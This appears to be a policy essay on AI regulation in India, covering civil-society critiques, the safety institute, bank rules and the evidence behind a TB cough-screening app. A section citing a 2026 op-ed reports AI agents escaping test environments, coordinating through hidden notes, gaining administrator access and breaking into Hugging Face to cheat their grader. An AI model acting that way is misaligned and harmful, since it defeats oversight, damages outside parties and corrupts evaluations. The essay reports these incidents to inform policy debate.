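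CSOH and IFF recommended banning predictive policing and the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. The lack of accuracy data supports a milder measure, such as compulsory testing and publication. Their case for banning mass surveillance rests more on liberty, since a system that recognised every face correctly would give people even more reason to avoid protests. That case also allows for targeted searches. The EU's AI Act, which they cited as a model, lets police with prior authorisation use live facial recognition to look for abducted people.

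They also wrote that Indian police use facial recognition in a "complete legal and regulatory vacuum". That overstates the gap, since they argued in the same passage that mass surveillance violates the constitutional right to privacy. India lacks a specific law on when the police may use the technology and who checks them.

### The binding rules that IFF opposed

IFF doesn't support every binding rule on AI. In October 2025 MeitY proposed requiring platforms to label synthetically generated information, with a label covering at least 10% of an image or video. IFF called the draft "well-intentioned but dangerously expansive", according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*. It thought the definition could cover satire and harmless edits, and the labels amounted to compelled speech. It also pointed out that the 2025 subcommittee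 report had found existing law sufficient for malicious synthetic media. IFF had told MeitY in March that existing laws were inadequate, but its examples then were profiling, data scraping and bias in gig work.

WITNESS, a human rights group, shared IFF's concerns about the draft and proposed an alternative, a risk-based framework that would require transparency from every part of the AI industry, not only from the platforms that carry the content.

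MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that they apply only to intermediaries. They would therefore not cover a police force's own use of facial recognition.

IFF's statement on the day, printed in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), made four main objections:

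- **Speed.** Platforms must obey a government takedown order within three hours, down from 36. IFF expected them to remove lawful posts automatically because nobody would have time to review them.
- **Scope.** The rules prohibit synthetic content that creates a "false document" or portrays a person or event in a way likely to deceive. IFF feared that this could catch parody and political commentary.
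- **Identity.** A platform may have to reveal a user's identity to a person who claims to be the victim, without a court order. IFF warned of harassment and vigilante action.
- **Monitoring.** Platforms must use technical measures, including automated tools, to block unlawful uploads. IFF argued that this conflicts with the legal immunity of intermediaries.

In the same statement, IFF wrote that AI technologies "do need to be regulated". It objected to a law that gives officials more power over speech with little involvement from judges.

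The joint report, which CSOH and IFF finished a few days later, is more measured. They acknowledged that MeitY had narrowed the definition and exempted routine editing and good-faith educational and research material, but found no explicit exemption for journalism, art or satire. The shorter deadlines are harder to defend, although a victim of a fake sexual image has an obvious interest in quick removal. A rule could meet both concerns by keeping the three-hour limit for intimate images and allowing more time for political content, where a mistaken removal does more harm to public debate.

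MeitY has since proposed labels that stay visible for the whole length of a video. IFF replied that platforms lose control of a video once people download and edit it, according to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*. IFF also complained of "consultation fatigue", because MeitY had changed the proposal while the public was still commenting on it. IFF counted comments from more than 5,000 people by the deadline.

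### CIS on audits, industry influence and exclusion

CIS's proposals were less sweeping than IFF's. In their comments for CIS, Mohandas and colleagues welcomed the subcommittee's plan to extend transparency to government systems, including those in law enforcement. They suggested adding audits so that someone would be responsible for acting on what transparency revealed, but did not say whether the law should require audits.

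To show that audits were already common, they cited CIS's survey of AI in Indian healthcare, conducted between January and April 2024. It found that 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies had audited or evaluated their privacy and security measures for data. The comments give two sets of sample sizes:

| Group | Number surveyed, in the text | Number under the chart |
|---|---|---|
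| Medical professionals | 150 | 133 |
| Healthcare institutions | 175 | 162 |
| Technology companies | 175 | 171 |

The lower numbers may count only the people who answered a particular question, but Mohandas and colleagues did not explain the difference. This matters less than what the survey measured, because a hospital can protect its patients' data well and still use a model that misses disease in darker skin. The answers are also self-reported. The survey therefore suggests that many organisations could cope with an audit requirement, but not that they already check their models for errors or bias.

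CIS also worried about who would advise the government. The subcommittee wanted to place a technical secretariat inside MeitY and bring in experts from industry. Mohandas and colleagues warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They proposed a cap on the share of industry representatives, full disclosure of experts' affiliations and seats for civil society.

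The proposal is still relevant because three industry associations sit on the government's current expert committee. But a cap on industry seats would not have prevented members of the subcommittee from also sitting on the committee that revised its draft. That would have required a rule on shared membership.

CIS objected to the techno-legal approach mainly on grounds of capacity and access. The subcommittee had borrowed the idea of "digital by design" governance from the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Mohandas and colleagues pointed out that those countries have better internet access and higher literacy than India, where a digital-first service could exclude many people. They cited a programme in Andhra Pradesh that put land records on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter. The programme had some success but also weakened local institutions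 and excluded marginalised people. CIS wanted the government to strengthen local institutions and map existing central and state rules before relying on technology to enforce those rules.

The Guidelines suggest giving everyone in the AI supply chain a permanent digital identity, so that investigators can trace who is liable. IFF feared that such tools, combined with Aadhaar and other public systems, would deepen surveillance. Better internet access and an offline option would partly address CIS's concern about the same approach, but addressing IFF's would require legal limits on what the state may trace.

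### Copyright and AI training

CIS wanted fewer copyright restrictions on AI developers than the subcommittee, which had read the law's exceptions as narrowly as the Guidelines later did. Mohandas and colleagues replied that it was "premature and unfounded" to presume that training on copyrighted material is infringement. They argued that training makes a "non-expressive" use of a work, meaning that the developer extracts patterns from the text and does not offer it to readers. They also considered the "fair dealing" exception more open-ended than the subcommittee had suggested. They added that lawmakers should write suitable exceptions if India wanted its own foundation models.

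The Delhi High Court has since provisionally taken a similar view. On 24 July 2026 it refused interim relief to the news agency ANI in its case against OpenAI. The court found at this preliminary stage that fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's work for training, as Nadkarni reported. It also found that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT's answers substantially reproduced its reports.

The ruling supports CIS's warning against presuming infringement, but the court could still decide differently after a full hearing. The exception, as CIS described it, covers private or personal use, including research, which does not clearly fit a company that sells access to its model. It also excludes computer programs, so it may not help a developer that trains on other people's code.

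The government has been slow to offer its own answer. Its committee on AI and copyright finished a working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It had still not prepared the second paper by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### What IFF and CIS might want from an AI law

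By early December 2026, MeitY had not released a text of the proposed AI law, and neither group appears to have published a detailed response to the proposal. Their earlier work gives a fair idea of what they would look for.

IFF would probably ask first whether the law binds the state. In a September op-ed, *From Guidelines to Law*, Jeet Pattanaik (2026), who belongs to neither group, similarly argued that the law should hold the government to the same standard as business. IFF wants a higher standard for the government, because people can often choose another company but not another police force. A law based on Vaishnaw's idea of industry responsibility could help the engineer in Pune without covering Delhi's crime-mapping system.

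IFF would also have reason to worry about who enforces the law. MeitY, which drafted the three-hour takedown rule, is now preparing this law too. If the statute let MeitY order changes to AI systems without independent review, it would repeat what IFF disliked about the rules on synthetic content.

CIS might start with how an AI law would fit with the rest of the legal system. In March 2025 it asked what had become of the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the IT Act. S. Krishnan had said that January that the ministry was in no hurry to pursue it. CIS's comments imply that if the government replaces the IT Act as well as passing an AI law, the government would have to redo much of its analysis of gaps in existing law.

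The consultation on MeitY's delayed paper will be an early test. In 2025, IFF complained that MeitY had initially allowed 20 days for comments, published its documents in English and accepted replies only through an online form. IFF asked for several languages, public hearings and the publication of every submission. MeitY could do all of this for the delayed paper without new legislation.

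## Which AI risks come first, and what AI in use in India shows

IFF and CIS based their arguments on harm that AI can already do to people such as pensioners and job applicants. Some governments abroad had instead started from the worry that frontier models might themselves become dangerous. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed to independent testing of their newest models, and Britain launched an AI safety institute to do some of it. In India, the debate over severe risks began with whether to set up such an institute.

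### Carnegie India's two essays on a safety institute

In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) urged the Indian government to open talks on setting one up. India had endorsed the idea at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but ten countries and the EU had since agreed to form a network for sharing tests and findings without India. An institute would give officials technical expertise and keep India in these discussions.

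They also expected companies to support an institute, because the ability to test AI "could help counteract burdensome regulation". Testing can do this only if someone acts on the results. Britain's institute had tested five models by mid-2024 but had no regulatory powers, while its EU counterpart could enforce the AI Act.

Three months later, Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, reported that the people he had consulted were split over an Indian institute. Supporters thought it could stop rich countries from setting the world's safety standards alone. Sceptics in industry and government feared another bureaucracy, and some asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to.

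Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, suggested a compromise that "does not even need to be called an institute". It would be a hub at a leading technology university or a centre for social projects, well away from regulation. Engineers from Kenya or Nauru could come to use cheap computing power and adapt open models for farming, water or health. Most of this is development work. Chaudhuri wanted the hub to meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley but did not explain how it would test a model for dangerous abilities.

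### What the IndiaAI Safety Institute became

The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, and its design resembles Chaudhuri's hub more than Britain's testing body. The IndiaAI Mission incubates it, and universities and companies join as partners and do research using Indian data, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. Each partner sets up its own "cell", and the institute divides the work among them, according to IndiaAI's call for partners.

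The projects funded under this part of the Mission show which risks the government put first. The themes of the early projects included bias, privacy, explainability, algorithm audits and machine unlearning (making a model forget particular data), according to a ministerial reply to the upper house, Rajya Sabha (2024). A second call drew more than 400 proposals, from which a committee chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Three of the five deal with deepfakes or forgery and one with gender bias in language models for farming. The fifth will build penetration-testing tools, which look for security holes in language models, as Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* reported. Of the five, it comes closest to the frontier testing discussed at Bletchley.

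The institute has had little visible effect. On 1 October 2026, some twenty months after the government announced it, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) called for one. A week later Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which leads one of the five projects, complained that India lacked its own benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. At the same time the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, asked for wider consultation on safety rules, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). India would be in a stronger position in such talks if it had its own test results.

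### Did existential risk distract India from present harm?

In their joint report of February 2026, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation complained about the early summits, writing that a "speculative existential risk narrative" had dominated AI safety and had drawn criticism for diverting attention from harm to privacy and fairness. They were reporting criticism made by others, but they chose the word "speculative" themselves.

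The charge may be fair to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but it doesn't fit India well. The government's safety money went almost entirely to problems that CSOH and IFF wanted it to address, such as bias and deepfakes. Mohanty and Sahu had put superintelligence among the matters that needed no new rules. According to the joint report itself, the 2025 Paris summit, which India co-chaired, had already turned away from catastrophic risk. A preoccupation with human extinction is therefore unlikely to be the reason India still has no specific law on police facial recognition.

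Events later in 2026 also made part of the risk less speculative. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from test environments at several leading labs. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, written in September by Balaraman Ravindran of CeRAI and Jayat Joshi, describes the most serious case (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026). By its account, copies of an unreleased model were stuck on an impossible problem when they found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server. They had internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six. Staff noticed only when the agents crashed the server.

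In a later security test, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. They did this to find out how their automated grader worked, so that they could cheat it more convincingly. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, and the lab took around two months to fully understand what had happened.

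This shows a limited loss of control that damaged an outside company, but it does not show that AI threatens human survival. Loss of control was one of the risks Mohanty and Sahu had wanted India to study. Ravindran and Joshi blamed commercial pressure as well as the technology, because investors had funded the labs on the promise of artificial general intelligence. They called for independent checks, tiered rules on access and mandatory incident reporting. They wrote that India's guidelines were "thoughtfully drawn up", but that the country still needed experts whose daily job was to measure and inspect.

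Ravindran had already asked for compulsory reporting in CeRAI's incident framework. The call for independent checks goes further than his own committee's guidelines.

### Banks, foreign models and what India can control

Financial regulators were quicker to treat frontier models as a practical problem. The Reserve Bank's June order to banks came before the worst agent incidents became public. Nadkarni reported that its deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed on 5 June that "Mythos-class" models were under discussion with the government. The name refers to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, restricted access to because of its hacking ability. Later that month the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on the risks of the models banks use, including AI bought from outside suppliers.

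The bank order makes it harder to separate frontier risk from present harm. A break-in at a bank in Lucknow would hurt ordinary depositors whether a policy paper classed it as one or the other. *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, gave a similar warning in September about AI-enabled cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation.

India also wants to use these models for defence. By July it was in talks with the United States about access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a restricted model for finding flaws in their software. Officials hoped to use it to test critical digital infrastructure, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). In *Build, Not Buy*, Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India also treats access to frontier models as a geopolitical problem,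 and urges India to think beyond building applications on other countries' infrastructure. He is concerned about dependence on foreign suppliers, which is a separate issue from the models' safety.

The IT ministry's first response to the agent incidents was cautious. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that ministry sources said on 21 September that India had no reason to slow its AI work, which focused on applications, and that a duty to report such incidents already existed. But a duty to report helps only after someone has noticed the problem, and in the Hugging Face case the lab's own staff were slow to understand what their agents had done.

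In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), two people in the industry disagreed about what India should do instead. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator that could demand tests and delay an unsafe release. He is a testing specialist, so his business could gain from such a rule. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, pointed out that India mostly deploys models made elsewhere. He wanted voluntary rules for model developers until an Indian lab trained at frontier scale, but binding rules for those who use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

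Mangalwedhe's division is easier to enforce because an Indian regulator can inspect a lender in Chennai far more easily than a training run in California. Neither this division nor a power to delay releases would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before the model's release. India probably has the most influence over foreign developers through its market. It could require evidence of independent testing before banks or government departments buy a frontier model. That would protect Indian users, but it would affect foreign training runs only if developers cared enough about those sales.

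### How Wadhwani AI's cough test works

Most AI used in Indian clinics and schools is far less capable than a frontier model. Wadhwani AI's best-known tool, Cough Against TB, is designed to identify people who may have tuberculosis (TB) of the lungs. The institute developed it with the health ministry's Central TB Division.

To screen someone for TB, a health worker signs in on an Android phone, explains the procedure in the person's language and asks for consent. The worker enters symptoms such as fever or weight loss, then holds the phone at arm's length and records a few coughs. Both people should wear masks. According to The National's *How artificial intelligence is helping Kashmir fight tuberculosis* (2023), the software converts the sound to a spectrogram, an image of how its frequencies change over time, which a neural network analyses for patterns linked to TB. The model combines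 the sound with the symptoms to produce a risk score.

If the app then rates the person as "likely" to have TB, the worker refers them for a laboratory test or other diagnosis. Otherwise, the app advises them to see a doctor if the symptoms continue. Wadhwani AI's *Terms of Use* describe the result as a screening, not a diagnosis.

Wadhwani AI's *Community health officers lead the charge for statewide AI based TB screening* quotes a health officer in Mizoram, in north-east India, praising the time the screening app saves. When it finds no likely case, she said, "we don't need to proceed with testing those patients". People with TB whom the app misses may therefore go home untested and infect others.

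### How accurate is it?

Wadhwani AI reports that, "on test data", the app correctly flagged 90% of people who had TB (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 60% of those who didn't (its specificity). The World Health Organization suggests at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a community test of this kind, according to *A dataset of Solicited Cough Sound for Tuberculosis Triage Testing*. The app meets the sensitivity target but not the specificity target.

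Suppose a health camp screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have TB. At the reported accuracy, the app would find nine of the ten and also flag 396 healthy people. Only about one in 45 people referred would have TB. That could still be worthwhile where the alternative is no screening, provided the laboratory can test 405 samples.

By July 2025 the app had screened more than 122,000 people and identified about 20,800 likely cases, according to Wadhwani AI. That is roughly 17%, but with a specificity of 60% the app would be expected to flag about 40%. Perhaps people at village camps are healthier than the clinic patients whose coughs trained the model, or perhaps the developers changed the threshold for a warning. In either case, the app's sensitivity in the field, which determines how many sick people it misses, may also differ from 90%.

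A field study that gave everyone a laboratory test, including the people the app had cleared, would settle the question. There appears to be no published study of this kind for Cough Against TB, and the terms of use do not give the size or make-up of the test data. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, warned that developers in this field often test their own cough models, which may make the results look too good, and that many studies choose patients who don't resemble the people in routine screening.

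India's TB programme can produce better evidence. A national research institute tested a different tool, which reads laboratory strips for drug-resistant TB, on 3,051 strips from ten laboratories. *AI Tool Shows High Accuracy in TB Drug-Resistance Screening, ICMR-NIRT Study Finds* (Verma, 2026) reports that the tool was 92–100% accurate and that experts had to correct its reading in 3–9% of cases. Reading a strip is simpler than judging a cough in a noisy village, but independent testing at several sites would work for the app too.

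Another Wadhwani AI tool ranks villages by the chance of undetected TB. *AI tools poised to transform global TB detection* reports that in national testing the tool was 71% accurate at identifying the most vulnerable fifth of villages. The study was then under peer review.

### Did it raise TB detection by 25%?

Sunil Wadhwani made the strongest claim for the app at the AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. He said the TB detection rate had risen 25% in the past year "thanks to our cough against TB", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships* (2026). He cited no study. Wadhwani AI's website gives a smaller increase in diagnoses, 12–16%, also without a source or a comparison group.

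A 25% rise in detected TB cases is hard to believe as a national figure. Wadhwani AI quotes WHO estimates which imply that India detects roughly 2.4 million cases a year, so a 25% rise would mean about 600,000 more. By July 2025 the app had flagged fewer than 21,000 people in total, many of whom presumably did not have TB. Use would have had to grow enormously in the following months, but in the ten months before July the number screened had risen only from about 100,000 to 122,000.

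Wadhwani may have meant a rise only in the places that use the app. A local rise of 12% or even 25% is plausible but would be hard to credit to the software alone. In Mizoram, charities supported special health camps while Wadhwani AI trained 300 health officers in TB diagnosis and in using the app. More camps and better-trained staff would find more cases even without AI. Comparing similar districts, some with the app and some with extra camps alone, would show how much the app adds.

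Wadhwani AI's largest figure is even weaker evidence of benefit. The institute claimed to have "reached" more than 190 million people across health, farming and education by January 2026. "Reached" could include both people cured of an illness and people sent a message they never read. On the same page, the institute gives two figures for farmers' grievances resolved through its advisory service, more than 5 million and more than 3 million. These figures measure activity, but a government deciding whether to pay for a tool needs to know what changed for the people who used it.

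### Are poor patients giving real consent?

The joint report by CSOH and IFF raised a different objection to medical AI, citing a 2021 study by Radhika Radhakrishnan. She found that some Indian projects gathered training data while treating patients, so poor and rural people could get care only by taking part in an experiment. Practitioners did not prioritise explaining this to them, and any consent was neither informed nor freely given. Radhakrishnan also feared that "spectacular technologies" would take money from basic reforms to the health system.

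This passage of the joint report does not name Wadhwani AI, so it is not evidence of misconduct by the institute. Wadhwani AI does not seem to have answered the study publicly, though its terms address part of the objection. They forbid health workers to screen anyone without informed consent, and require a parent's consent for children aged seven to seventeen. Someone would need to observe the camps to find out whether a tired officer can follow these rules in a crowd.

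The terms are less clear about research. The health worker who accepts them allows Wadhwani AI to use "your data" for research and to improve the app. That wording alone does not establish whether "your data" includes the patient's cough, or whether the patient must agree separately. A simple remedy would be to ask the patient separately about screening and research, and to promise that refusing the research use will not affect care.

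Consent is harder to apply to the institute's work in schools. Wadhwani told the summit that one state had made its AI reading test mandatory for all 3 million children in the relevant age group. Their families can't easily refuse, so the case for using the tool has to rest on evidence that it helps children read.

Wadhwani AI describes its approach as "deployment-first" and its view of responsible AI as keeping people at the centre of decisions. At the summit it hosted a session with CeRAI on "moving beyond ethical theory to practical governance", according to Wadhwani AI (2026). It doesn't specify in either statement which legal duties it would accept. Wadhwani AI's *Cough for TB*, the terms for a version of its TB app that the public can use without a health worker, warns that the model may have biases that "haven't surfaced yet" and asks users to report them by email. Users will rarely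 be able to do so, because someone wrongly told that she is unlikely to have TB won't know that the app was wrong, let alone whether it is wrong more often for women than for men.

### Gender bias and gig work

Digital Futures Lab is working on this sort of hidden bias with government support. With Karya, a company that produces language data, it is carrying out the safety institute's project on farming models. The lab's *From Code to Consequence* examined gender bias in language models, and its *Human in the Loop* project explored possible futures. Farming advice is a sensible place to look for bias. A chatbot that treats every farmer as a male landowner might recommend a loan that requires a land title. That advice could be accurate for most users but useless to a woman who works her husband's family's fields. Wadhwani AI alone counts some 498,000 messages exchanged with its farming chatbot,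 so even an uncommon fault could affect many people.

A developer can fix that kind of fault voluntarily once a test reveals it, because better advice is also in its interest. Gig work, which CeRAI studied in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, is different because a platform may save money from a decision that harms a courier, such as lowering his pay. The platform could choose to explain the change and let him appeal to a person, but it has little reason to if he is easy to replace. Couriers therefore probably need a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. Regulators could enforce that right against the platform in India, wherever the model behind the app was trained.
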